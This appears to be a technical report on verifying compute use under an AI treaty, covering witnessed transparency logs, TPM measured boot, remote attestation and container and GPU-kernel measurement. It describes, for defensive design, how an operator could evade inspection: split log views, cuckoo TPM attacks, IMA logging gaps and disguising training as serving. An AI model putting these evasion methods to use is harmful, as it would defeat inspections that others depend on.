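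A blockchain doesn't prevent split views by itself, because the operator can write the heads of both logs into it. The parties must agree in advance on one account, read every head posted from it, and check that each extends the last. Alternatively, special hardware can make this check before anything reaches the chain. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains (2025)* describes a design that rules out conflicting versions by combining a central ledger, a blockchain and a trusted execution environment (a protected area inside a processor). For a treaty with a few members, a blockchain looks more useful as a backup to named witnesses than as a substitute, particularly since it makes the timing of every head public.

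### Seven witnesses for the June facility

An agreement might give the inspector's side two witnesses and the operator's side two, and assign the other three to two neutral states and the treaty's secretariat. With five signatures required, the operator's two can't produce a split view unless one of the other three joins them, and the inspector's two can't halt the log to create a crisis.

If the inspector's side finds that too risky, the rules can specify who must sign as well as how many. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into regions, each with its own threshold. The treaty could require at least one of the five signatures to come from the inspector's side. The inspector's two witnesses could then sign different logs only if they never compared heads. But the inspector's side could also stop the log at any time by withholding both signatures.

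The parties must also decide how often the operator sends a head. If it sent one every ten minutes, it would send 4,320 during the June job. Even if the log grew by 1,000 entries a second, each consistency proof would be only about two kilobytes, so the proofs would add little traffic. Syta and colleagues ran a time-stamping service with a new round every ten seconds.

The operator can still rewrite entries added since the last signed head. If the witnesses sign a head at 14:00 and job 42 starts at 14:03, an administrator can change the job's name until the witnesses sign the next head at 14:10. After that, the witnesses will refuse any log in which the entry has changed. When an inspection is announced in August, the operator can therefore rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without detection. It can add a new entry dated June, but the first head that covers the entry will carry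 an August time, so the inspector can reject any entry dated much earlier than the first head that covers it.

A late head widens this gap. If the 14:10 head never arrives, the operator can rewrite entries until 14:20, and a six-hour outage leaves six hours of entries open to rewriting. Cables do fail, so the agreement needs a rule for late heads. The rule could require the operator to send a head on schedule even if nothing has happened, and any gap could trigger extra checks on the jobs that ran during it. Separate lines to the seven witnesses would help to find the cause. If five received the head and two didn't, the fault is probably with the two or their lines. If none received it, the fault is more likely at the facility.

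Someone must also record when a head arrives. In Cankaya's design, which sends out hashes of network traffic, the operator and the inspector both record when they receive each hash. The monitoring devices don't add timestamps, because a device could hide information in the last digits. The operator might also drop hashes on the way to the inspector, so Cankaya suggests that the devices sign running tree roots, which would reveal that hashes were missing.

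An operator can also delay an inspector who fetches heads from it instead of receiving them from witnesses. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes how a log could keep returning an old head, or move the inspector through later heads very slowly, while the witnesses sign newer ones. Every head the inspector sees is genuine, so the inspector has no proof of misbehaviour afterwards. The proposed remedy is to include a timestamp in each head and have witnesses check it.

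*tlog cosignature* defines the current format, in which each witness's signature includes the time. The witness states that, at that moment, this was the largest consistent version of the log it had seen. An inspector can therefore insist on five signatures less than ten minutes old. An honest witness that has signed a newer head won't sign the old one again, so the overlap rule applies here too, and the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to keep the inspector on an old head for longer than that. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists the delivery of fresh heads to readers like the inspector as an open problem.

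### What the heads give away

Without an added random number, log entries are as easy to guess as the June record. Suppose the inspector knows 50 likely job names, and each job uses a multiple of eight GPUs, up to 8,000, and can start at any minute in June. That gives 50 × 1,000 × 43,200, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. A good gaming GPU can compute that many SHA-256 hashes in about a second.

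The random number, often called a salt, must be different for each entry. If the whole log shared one salt, opening a single entry would reveal it. The inspector could then guess the contents of a neighbouring entry and check the guess against that entry's hash, which is included in the inclusion proof. At 1,000 entries a second, 32-byte salts for June would fill about 83 GB. Instead of storing them all, the operator could compute each salt from a secret key and the entry's number, and store only the key.

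An operator might claim to have lost the salt for an entry it wants to hide. Cankaya's rule for the hashed traffic would also suit this case. Under that rule, an operator fails the check if it can't produce data that matches a hash it has committed to.

Salts don't hide the size of the log, which every head in the witness protocol includes. If the log grows by 200 entries in one interval and 9,000 in the next, a witness can infer that many jobs started or that a large one crashed. Over months, a rival could estimate how busy the cluster is and perhaps how reliable its chips are. If the operator sent a head after every job instead of at fixed times, the timing alone would reveal the job schedule.

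A fixed timetable solves the timing problem, and dummy entries can bring every interval up to the same number of entries. If the entries are salted, nobody can tell a dummy from a real one until the operator opens it. Cankaya also proposes forwarding messages in batches or at random times. Batching every few hours would hide more than batching every ten minutes but would give the operator more time to rewrite the log, so the two sides will probably disagree about the interval.

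### Where the witnesses' knowledge ends

Anchoring establishes what the operator logged and when, so it doesn't expose a job that was logged under a false name from the start. All seven witnesses can honestly sign the log head that covers that job. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, separates the checks on whether a log operates correctly from the check on whether its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often forget one or more of these checks.

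In Certificate Transparency, a website's owner can usually check the entries by searching the logs for certificates they never ordered. Syta and colleagues also imagine witnesses who check more than the order of entries, for example by rebuilding a program from its source code before signing its hash. The June job has no counterpart to the website owner, so the inspector needs evidence from the machines.

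## How does measured boot show what software a machine started?

Each of the 1,000 machines in the June job is a server with a main processor, eight GPUs and, typically, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, or a protected part of the firmware, that stores hashes of software and signs reports of them. In a measured boot, each program that helps to start the machine sends the TPM a hash of the next program, called a measurement, before running it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes this procedure for routers and switches, and it works in much the same way for a GPU server.

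### From power-on to the scheduler's agent

The server starts in stages:

1. A small piece of boot code measures the rest of the firmware.
2. The firmware measures the boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel measures the GPU driver and then the scheduler's agent, the program that receives jobs from Slurm and starts them on this machine.

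The last step needs a Linux feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files before the system uses them. Scripts and containers that jobs load later are harder to cover.

The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into one. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement:

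PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The registers for these stages start at a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine powers on. If all the measurements went into one register, with *f* for the firmware, *l* for the loader, *k* for the kernel and *d* for the driver, it would end up as:

PCR = H(H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ l) ‖ k) ‖ d)

Measured boot builds a hash chain like the one for log entries, so changing any program or the loading order changes the final value.

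A modified program can't erase the evidence that it started. Suppose the operator installs a modified kernel that hides training jobs. The loader measures this kernel and sends the measurement to the TPM before running it. The kernel can then send the TPM more measurements, including false ones, but it can't remove the loader's measurement. A modified loader could send the approved kernel's hash and start a different kernel, but the firmware would already have recorded the modified loader's hash.

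No earlier program can measure the first code that runs, which is called the root of trust for measurement. If this code sends false hashes, no later measurement can be trusted. In *Problems with the Static Root of Trust for Measurement*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined a Dell laptop and found that its root of trust did not meet all the requirements of the specifications.

Real machines spread the measurements over several registers, so that an update to one kind of software leaves the other values unchanged. Fedorkow and colleagues give the usual assignment, which includes:

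| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Firmware code and its settings |
| 4 and 5 | Boot loader and its settings |
| 7 | Keys and rules for checking the boot loader's signature |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the boot loader, such as the kernel |
| 10 | Measurements by the running system, such as the driver and the scheduler's agent |

### The event log and the quote

A single register may combine thousands of measurements, and nobody can recover them from its value. The server therefore keeps an event log that lists each piece of software and its hash in loading order. An administrator can edit this log, but the inspector can recompute the registers from it and compare them with the TPM's. If the line for the modified kernel is missing, the values won't match.

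The inspector gets the register values in a quote, a report that the TPM signs with its attestation key:

1. The inspector sends the server a fresh random number, or nonce, of up to 32 bytes.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the requested registers, its clock and its counts of restarts.
3. The server returns the quote and the event log.
4. The inspector checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the log entries with reference values, the hashes that known software should produce.

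The nonce prevents the operator from answering in June with a quote from May. Fedorkow and colleagues also say the inspector should distrust a quote that takes too long to arrive.

An operator could create a signing key in ordinary software and use it to sign any quote, so the inspector has to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. The TPM's maker gives each chip a permanent endorsement key and signs a certificate for it. To register an attestation key, the inspector encrypts a secret so that a TPM will release it only if it holds both the endorsement key and that attestation key. Returning the correct secret shows that both keys are in the same chip. For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues want the manufacturer to certify the attestation key before shipping and to put the device's serial number in the certificate. They also require that the key sign only quotes, so that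 an administrator can't compose a false quote and have the TPM sign it.

The internet's standards body has agreed on names for everyone involved. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these roles, among others:

| Role | Task | In the June facility |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A GPU server with its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs | The TPM's maker |
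| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes to compare with | The makers of the firmware, operating system and driver |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | The inspector's technical staff |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The inspector's government |

A company that attests its own servers often runs the verifier too. That would be useless here, because the inspector would receive only the operator's verdict on itself. The inspector could instead run the verifier or leave it to the treaty's secretariat. The secretariat could report only whether each server passed, so the rival state would not learn which programs and versions the operator runs. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this information helps an attacker by showing which known weaknesses to try.

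### Refusing code and recording it

Measured boot records the software a machine starts but does not block any of it. Many servers also have secure boot, a separate feature in which each stage of startup checks the digital signature on the next stage and refuses to start it unless an approved key made the signature.

An owner can often add keys to secure boot's approved list. If the operator adds its own key and signs the modified kernel with it, secure boot will start that kernel. Measured boot will record an unfamiliar hash for the kernel, and register 7 will reflect the extra key. But it won't stop the kernel from running, so the inspector finds out only from the next quote. Secure boot also accepts any old version with a valid signature, including one with a known security hole, while a measurement identifies the exact version.

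The measurements described so far depend on a chain that begins at power-on, the "static" root of trust. This chain includes all of the firmware, which is large and often has bugs. Kauer's *OSLO* describes ways to attack systems that rely on the static root and proposes using the "dynamic" root of trust in newer processors instead. A special instruction starts a new chain after the machine has started. The processor measures a chosen piece of code, sends the hash to the TPM and runs the code in a protected environment. Kauer's boot loader used AMD's version of the instruction, and Intel has its own.

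The hash goes into register 17. At power-on, every bit in this register is one, and only the processor's special instruction can set the register to zero before extending it. Ordinary software can also extend the register, but it would start from the wrong value and could never reach the right result. The new chain is shorter because it doesn't depend on every program that ran since power-on, but the inspector still has to trust the processor's maker. The two methods can be used together. For example, Intel's published rules for one version of Linux compare register 0 with a fixed value and check register 17 against its event log.

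### The other computers in the server

The main processor's measurement chain leaves out several small computers in the same case. The management controller lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely, and it runs its own operating system even when the server is off. Network cards, GPUs and the switches that connect the servers also have their own processors and firmware. A training job could pass data through a modified network card while every register on the main TPM had the expected value.

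Many of these parts have no TPM. A common substitute is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs only a little extra hardware. The maker puts a secret, *s*, in each chip. When the chip starts, fixed code hashes the first layer of firmware, *F*, and computes roughly:

derived secret = H(s ‖ H(F))

It then blocks access to *s* until the next restart and passes only the derived secret to the firmware, which uses it to generate signing keys. Modified firmware would receive a different secret and generate different keys, so it couldn't sign with the key in the maker's certificate. Later layers can repeat the step.

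The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for the messages that carry such evidence inside the server. The main processor requests a component's certificates, sends it a nonce and receives signed measurements. GPUs can also produce such reports, though the details differ.

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several such parts a composite device. A lead attester, here probably the main processor, collects evidence from the other parts and passes it on. A part that isn't queried doesn't appear in the report, so the inspector has to check the report against an inventory of each server's parts to make sure none is missing.

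The same problem exists between servers. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which some chips follow the rules and others exchange data with them without logging it. They suggest that each compliant chip require a certificate from its neighbours before communicating with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted links between components, which could help show which chips form a cluster.

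No current system seems to cover a whole data center in this way. Processors, GPUs and network chips can each attest to themselves, but Aarne (2025) calls the result a patchwork in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. He proposes joining the pieces and adding tamper-evident cameras, and he sees the lack of precise standards as an obstacle to any agreement that would depend on such standards.

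### Checking a thousand servers

Keylime, an open-source system, can already check many machines. It has an agent on each server, a registrar that checks the TPM's certificate and stores its keys, and a verifier that repeatedly requests quotes. If a server fails a check, Keylime can warn the others to stop trusting it. At one quote per server per minute, the June job would produce 43.2 million quotes, which software would have to check automatically.

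Keylime's usual customer owns the servers and fears intruders. In the June facility, the inspector or the secretariat would have to run the registrar and the verifier. The operator could still run the agent, because it only passes on data that the TPM has signed.

The inspector may not want to send a separate nonce to each server. Birkholz and colleagues also allow a trusted party to regularly send out shared values, called epoch IDs. The witnesses' signatures on each log head could serve this purpose. The operator can't predict them without the other witnesses' keys, so a quote that includes them must be newer than that head. If a new value came out every ten minutes, the operator would still have up to ten minutes to prepare an answer.

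Reference values take more work than quotes. For the early stages, the firmware's maker can publish one expected value per version, because the same code always runs in the same order. Once the operating system is running, programs start at slightly different times, so two identical servers can have different values in register 10. The inspector then has to check each entry in the event log against a list of approved hashes. This also keeps the list short. For six components with three approved versions each, it needs 18 hashes, rather than a value for each of the 729 possible combinations.

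According to Intel, two machines with the same version of ESXi, an operating system for running virtual machines, may need different reference values if they have different add-on packages. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed a common format for reference values as a draft in early 2026.

Each update produces new hashes. Suppose the driver's maker releases an urgent security fix. The operator can keep running the vulnerable driver until the inspector approves the fix, or install the fix immediately and have 1,000 servers report an unknown hash. If the inspector tolerates unknown hashes for three days after every release, the operator could run other software during that time. An agreement could instead let the operator install the update immediately, provided that it stores a copy of the file for the inspector to hash and examine later.

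A matching hash identifies a program but gives little information about what it does. That is acceptable for a widely used driver that outside experts have studied, but the operator may have written the scheduler's agent itself. If the operator supplies both the agent and its reference value, a match shows only that the two are consistent. Someone on the inspector's side has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the installed file. If the chip's designer is also untrusted, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides compute the reference values together by simulating a compliant start-up in an environment that keeps the operator's code private.

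### What happened between two quotes?

The registers record software that the machine started in the past. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but as Birkholz and colleagues explain, it doesn't show when the measurements took place. The machine's state can also change immediately after the quote.

Suppose the inspector requests a quote from every server at noon each day. At 12:10 the operator restarts all 1,000 servers with a modified kernel and trains until 11:30 the next morning. It then restarts them with the declared software, and they pass the noon check with genuine quotes even though they spent more than 23 hours on training.

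The counters in the quote make this harder. The Arch Linux manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines the reset count as the number of TPM resets since someone last cleared the chip. If the count was 41 at noon on 1 June and is still 41 at noon on 2 June, the server has not restarted in between. The daily switch would raise the count by two. Clearing the TPM sets the count back to zero, so the inspector should also be suspicious if it falls. The TPM's clock provides another check. It stops when the chip has no power, and otherwise should advance by about 2.59 billion milliseconds in 30 days. But an administrator with the right password can set the clock forward.

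A higher count doesn't show what ran between the restarts. Large clusters restart servers often, after faults and updates, and the operator would say that this was maintenance. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware was present the whole time:

- A firmware update could permanently remove the option to turn off secure boot. Makers have tried this before, but attackers found ways around it.
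- A hardware counter could add one for every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a 64-bit counter would take about 390 years to overflow.
- The inspector could give the system software an encrypted password at start-up, which the software keeps only in working memory and returns on request. A restart would erase the password.
- Electricity meters outside the chips could show whether they ran without interruption.
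- The inspector could ask for quotes at random times and demand an answer too quickly for the operator to restart the server first.

Random requests work well for detecting a large hidden job, because the operator has to avoid all of them. If each server received one request a week on average, an hour of hidden training on all 1,000 servers would coincide with about six requests, and the chance that no request would arrive during that hour would be roughly 0.3 percent. The servers need a permanent connection for this, which Baker and colleagues warn may conflict with an air gap, the practice of keeping sensitive machines off outside networks.

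All these methods involve restarts or firmware. An attacker who takes over the running kernel through a security hole doesn't need to restart anything, and the register still holds the original kernel's measurement.

### A genuine TPM in the wrong machine

The operator may also answer the inspector's request with a quote from a TPM outside the machine under inspection. Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008). Malicious software on the inspected machine forwards the nonce to a TPM that the attacker controls. That TPM signs a quote for approved software, which the malicious software passes to the inspector. The signature, the nonce and the maker's certificate all pass the inspector's checks, because the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM.

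Parno put the error into formal logic. His model of how users decide to trust a computer contains this rule:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In Parno's model, the user accepts a computer's claim that a particular TPM is installed in it. If malicious software makes the claim, the model leads to the contradiction that the computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno argued that the remedy is to replace this assumption with better evidence of where the TPM is.

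Cutting the network connection isn't enough, because someone who physically holds a TPM may be able to extract its key, and a program on the inspected machine could then imitate the chip. Measuring the delay doesn't work either, because the TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, and that time varied widely. A signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times in an average signing time.

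For the June facility, the attack is easier than Parno's example suggests. Birkholz and colleagues note that another component has to send a TPM its measurements. The TPM doesn't examine the machine around it, so the operator could mount 1,000 separate TPM chips on a bench, send each the hashes of the declared software, and collect their quotes without needing a second set of servers.

Parno considered several remedies, including a port for talking directly to the TPM, a third-party certificate linking the TPM to its machine, and a hash of the TPM's public key printed on the computer's case. He thought the port was the most secure, but that the printed hash was the best option manufacturers were likely to adopt. He was trying to protect users who could vouch for the physical security of their own computers. In the June facility, however, the inspector's opponent can open the machines and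 replace the printed hashes.

Inspectors therefore have to establish by physical inspection which TPM belongs to each server. When the operator installs the servers, inspectors could open each case, connect their own equipment directly to the TPM and read its public key. They would record the key with the server's serial number and rack position, then close the case with a tamper-evident seal. From then on, they would accept a quote from that server only if the recorded key had signed it, so they would reject a quote from a separate TPM on a bench, which would have a different key.

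Inspectors would have to return to check the seals, but they could check a random sample. If the operator had opened 100 of the 1,000 servers, examining 30 at random would find at least one of them with a probability of about 96 percent. This depends on seals that the operator can't open and restore unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues consider tamper protection essential for such mechanisms and say that it may have to withstand attacks by states. They list this among the problems that still need research.

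## Can scripts, containers and kernels compiled during a job be measured?

Once a seal ties each TPM to its server, the inspector can tell which firmware, operating system, GPU driver and scheduler's agent the 1,000 machines started. The June job begins only after these are running. The agent starts a container, which bundles a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The program is a Python script that calls PyTorch, which generates new machine code for the GPUs while the job runs. The boot measurements cover none of this, and the generated code doesn't yet exist at boot.

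### Files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the Linux feature that measures the driver and the agent, can keep measuring while the server is on. A policy sets which files and operations it covers, such as every program that any user runs. IMA logs the path and hash of each file and extends register 10. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) use a stricter mode in which IMA also reports an error if the hash is wrong. They note that an administrator can add rules to a running policy but can't override earlier ones. This means he can't turn measurement off halfway through June unless he takes over the Linux kernel itself.

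The inspector needs a reference value for every file that the policy covers. Keylime, the open-source system for checking many servers, has a tool that builds a list of these values from a Linux distributor's software packages. Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* describes how a distributor can also sign its files, so that a valid signature replaces an entry on the list. For files that change, Red Hat has the administrator generate the reference values, so an inspector who suspects the administrator can't rely on them.

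*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a test in which researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut off the one that ran it.

Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described two gaps in the log to the Linux developers in 2025. One is that IMA logs an unchanged file only once between restarts. If the agreement allows a one-hour training test on 1 June, the operator could run the same program again for the next 29 days without adding a line to the log.

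The other gap is that the operator could run a training program from a directory that the verifier ignores, then move it elsewhere on the same file system. IMA treats it as the same file and doesn't log it again, so the only entry has a path that the verifier skips. Keylime's users often ignore some paths to keep the list manageable, and the sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* also leaves whole file systems unmeasured. An inspector would have to examine every such exception.

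Researchers have extended IMA to containers and to text files it normally misses. But *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that these extensions still depend on a correct Linux kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine them.

### Scripts

If the operator types "python run.py", Linux executes the Python interpreter, which reads run.py. If IMA's policy covers only executed files, it records the hash of Python, which is the same for every script. If the operator runs the script directly, IMA records the script too. Wang found that these two ways of starting a script gave drastically different attestation results. The policy could cover every file that programs read, but Wang suspected that this would be unmanageable and unbearably slow. For an AI job, it would also mean hashing the model's weights and all the training data.

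Linux now has a way for the interpreter to ask for permission. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The interpreter opens the script and asks Linux whether it would allow someone to execute that file.
2. Linux applies its usual checks and answers without running anything.
3. The interpreter runs the script or refuses, depending on the answer and on two settings.

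One setting requires interpreters to refuse files that fail the check, and the other requires them to refuse commands that a user types in or passes as a snippet of text. Both are off by default, but interpreters should still run the check so that administrators can see which scripts would fail. They should check the open file instead of its path, because an attacker could otherwise swap the file between the check and the run. The *History log* of this document shows that the feature arrived in Linux 6.14, together with a hook for IMA. IMA can therefore measure a script even when the operator passes it to an interpreter.

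Linux can't force an interpreter to check a script before running it, so the inspector has to approve the hash of a Python version that checks the main script and every module it imports, and do the same for any other interpreter in the container. Even then, a script can download code or assemble it in memory, and Python can run that code without it ever being saved to a file. Someone has to read the approved script to make sure it doesn't do this.

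### Containers

A container makes the list of hashes much shorter. Its image consists of layers of files and a manifest that lists each layer's hash, so the hash of the manifest, called the image digest, identifies the exact contents of every file in the image. The June scheduler record gives only a disk path for the container, but an agreement could require the digest instead. A name such as "chat-server:latest" wouldn't be enough, because its owner can attach it to a different image at any time. A signature on the digest shows who approved the image.

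The server normally checks the image's digest when it downloads the image, so an administrator could change the unpacked files afterwards. A read-only verified file system prevents this. Linux's version, dm-verity, builds a Merkle tree over the blocks of a disk and checks each block against the root hash when a program reads it. If the server measures that root hash before the job starts, the measurement covers every script in the image, whichever interpreter reads it. It doesn't cover shared storage that the job connects to later.

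Confidential containers add protection from the machine's owner by running in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough to hold a whole operating system. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a policy that lists the digests of the permitted images. The host places the hash of this policy in the virtual machine's attestation report at launch. Inside the virtual machine, a small program compares the policy it received with that hash before starting the container. The inspector checks the measurement of the virtual machine, the hash of the policy and the image digest in the policy. To run a different image, the operator would have to start a virtual machine with a different policy hash, which the inspector would see in the next report.

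### One container that trains or serves

All these hashes can match while the job does something the operator didn't declare. Many AI companies use the same software for several kinds of work and choose between them with settings. For the June job, the two versions might look like this:

| Part of the job | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | llm-stack | the same image |
| Script | run.py | the same script |
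| Command-line flag | --mode=serve | --mode=train |
| Configuration file, job.yaml | a finished model and a port for prompts | a dataset, a learning rate and a folder for new weights |
| Environment variable | SAVE_WEIGHTS=0 | SAVE_WEIGHTS=1 |

A log of executed files would be identical in both cases. The policy in the 2019 bare-metal test also covered files that root read, but the June job runs as svc-inference, so IMA would still not record job.yaml. Thomas and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a gateway that filters email between two networks. Its filtering programs are general, and their configuration files determine which messages get through, so the security goal specifies the authorised configuration file as well as the program.

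Flags and environment variables are not files. *A Toolkit for Runtime Detection of Userspace Implants* (2019) lists environment variables among the things that measuring file images misses. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, Keylime can check only the boot log, IMA's log and the TPM's registers, so it can check these settings only if they are recorded in one of those places. Before starting a job, the scheduler's agent could write the full command, the environment variables and the hash of each configuration file to a log, then extend a register with the hash of that entry. In a confidential container, the policy can fix the command and the variables in advance.

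The operator may object that learning rates and folder names are trade secrets. A short configuration file is as easy to guess from its hash as a log entry is, so it also needs a salt, which could be a random comment line in the file. The approved script must also ignore new settings after the job starts, or log each change. Otherwise, the operator could start the job in serving mode and then switch it to training.

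### GPU code that the job generates

A GPU runs small programs that engineers also call kernels, though they have nothing to do with the Linux kernel. Some come ready-made with PyTorch, and the job generates others as it runs:

1. torch.compile, a feature of PyTorch, records the operations in a piece of Python code and writes source code for GPU kernels that combine them.
2. Triton, an open-source compiler, translates this source code into PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia's GPUs, and then has Nvidia's assembler turn it into machine code.
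3. The driver for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, loads the machine code onto the GPU. If a program supplies only PTX, the driver compiles it first and usually keeps the result in a cache on disk.

The main processor never executes the GPU machine code compiled during a job, so Linux handles it as data and IMA's rules for executed files don't apply. A list of expected hashes wouldn't work well, because the compiler's output depends on the GPU model, the software versions and often the size of the inputs. The compiler may also time several variants and keep the fastest, so two identical servers can produce different machine code for the same calculation.

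One option is to allow only an approved compiler and approved inputs. If the inspector has approved the script, PyTorch, Triton, the assembler and the driver, any GPU kernel they generate should follow from approved source code, and nobody needs to hash it. This adds almost no overhead while the job runs. However, the operator could place other machine code in the kernel cache before the job starts, so the cache would have to be empty at the start or part of the measured image. The approved software must also offer no other way to load GPU code.

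Another option is to require reproducible compiler output. The operator compiles all GPU kernels before the job, for fixed input sizes, and records the tuning choices. The inspector's staff repeat the compilation and compare the hashes, and the job may load only kernels on the resulting list. This gives the clearest evidence but is less flexible, because a prompt of unexpected length may need a kernel that isn't on the list. The operator could add slower general-purpose kernels for such cases.

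The parties can also let the job compile whatever it needs and have the driver log the hash of each GPU kernel before loading it. The hashing has to take place in the driver or the GPU, because a job could skip hashing done in its own libraries. The inspector can later pick an entry and demand the matching code. If each of the 8,000 GPUs loads 500 kernels during June, the log will have four million entries, which Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could log in about 38 minutes.

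Waiting for the log need not slow a job much. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule for a different purpose. Its system runs AI agents on an Nvidia H100 GPU and records every message to an outside service in a tamper-evident log before sending it. This added 0.44 percent to the time the agents took for a set of tasks. GPU kernels mostly load near the start of a job, so the delay would probably affect the first minutes more than the rest of the month.

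Even a complete list of GPU kernels may not distinguish training from serving, because both consist largely of matrix multiplications and can use the same kernels for them. Training normally also uses special kernels to adjust the weights, but an operator could build that step from ordinary addition and multiplication. Baker and colleagues consider verifying a job's code "despite any potential obfuscation" an open research problem, even when the inspector can already verify the system software.

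### When data acts as code

Wang traced the problem with scripts to the difficulty of distinguishing code from data. Linux treats run.py as data that Python reads, while Python treats run.py as code and job.yaml as data. If job.yaml can list the operations to perform and their order, it is also a program.

An operator could exploit this in a server that runs models from files. Some file formats describe a model as a sequence of mathematical operations, and the server carries out whatever operations the file contains. The operator could write a "model" whose operations improve a set of weights. Each "prompt" would contain training data and the current weights, and each "answer" would contain the improved weights. Every program in the container would match its reference value, even though the server spent the month training.

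The inspector could require a hash of the model file too, but the operator could move the list of operations into the prompts. A hash helps only if someone has examined the data behind it, and a busy service receives new prompts every second. There is also no general test for dangerous inputs, because by Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way.

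An attacker can also use data to exploit a programming error in an approved program and take it over. Thomas and colleagues warn that Linux is just as vulnerable to such attacks inside a confidential virtual machine as outside one. They describe the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer, which repeatedly checks the running kernel for the lasting changes an intruder needs to stay in control. These checks can reveal attacks that don't show up in the boot registers.

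Restricting the system can at least narrow the gap. Thomas and colleagues recommend doing so until the property of interest depends on a few predictable parts that someone can measure. For the June job, the inspector could approve only a server that handles one type of model, keeps the weights read-only and can't write to shared storage. The trick with the disguised model would fail because the server wouldn't accept a list of operations.

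Another approach is to check what a job does as well as what it loaded. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for computing clusters that checks the behaviour of AI agents every second against a profile of permitted actions. It can catch a program that has an approved hash but does something outside the profile. It won't flag actions that the profile allows by omitting a resource or setting a limit too high. The system also depends on the integrity of the Linux kernel, the program that collects the data and the scheduler's controls, all of which the operator runs in the June facility.

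### Slowdowns and false alarms

In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) tried to reduce the dependence on Linux. AMD's confidential virtual machines let some code run at a higher privilege level than the operating system, and Mao and Chang put a monitor at that level. Before a program or library runs, Linux sends a request to the monitor, which hashes the code, logs the hash and decides whether the code may run. A modified Linux kernel can't change the monitor's log, but the design still depends on Linux to send every request.

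With the monitor enforcing its rules, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long as usual to start, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. Loading 16 libraries took about 2.6 times as long. A shortcut reduced that to about 1.3 times by rejecting unlisted files early, so it wouldn't speed up a job that loads only listed files.

These delays occur only when code loads. If the June job normally took ten minutes to start and now took nine times as long, it would lose 80 minutes out of 30 days, or about 0.2 percent. The loss could be larger, because the test stopped at one megabyte and PyTorch's GPU libraries are hundreds of megabytes. The monitor also blocks processor code that a program generates in memory, which would stop some Python libraries from working. Thomas and colleagues report a slowdown of about 1.3 percent for their whole system, but they measured it on an email gateway,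 which is a much lighter load than an AI job.

False alarms may cause more trouble than lost speed. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises an experiment with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates made machines fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with them. The experimenters also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection. Automatically generated lists of approved files reduced both problems. In the June facility, the operator could install updates only from its own copy of the distributor's packages, and the inspector's verifier could generate the new list from that copy before the updates were installed.

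### Code that the operator keeps secret

The inspector can obtain PyTorch, Triton and Python from their public sources and calculate the reference values independently. The operator's own script may be secret, which raises the same problem as the scheduler's agent, because a match with the operator's own reference value doesn't show what the program does. There are several ways to link the hash to code that someone has examined:

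| Method | What the inspector learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Which source code produced the installed program | Someone on the inspector's side must see the source |
| Attested build | Which source hash belongs to the program, without seeing either | It depends on a TEE and its maker |
| Escrow | Nothing at first, and the source code if a dispute arises | The custodian may leak the code or side with one party |
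| Joint build in a protected environment | A reference value that both sides calculated together | Both sides must trust the room and its equipment |

A build is reproducible if the same source code and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation. The inspector's staff can then read the source, compile it and compare the hashes. Compilation hardly matters for a plain Python script, since the server runs the source file itself, but secret libraries often exist only in compiled form.

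In an attested build, a TEE takes the place of the inspector's staff. Imamura combines this idea, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025, with an attested audit:

1. The operator gives the secret source code to a builder, a publicly known program in a TEE. The builder compiles the code and issues a signed report that links the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program.
2. An auditor, another publicly known program in a TEE, runs agreed tests on the same source and issues a signed report that links the source hash to the results.
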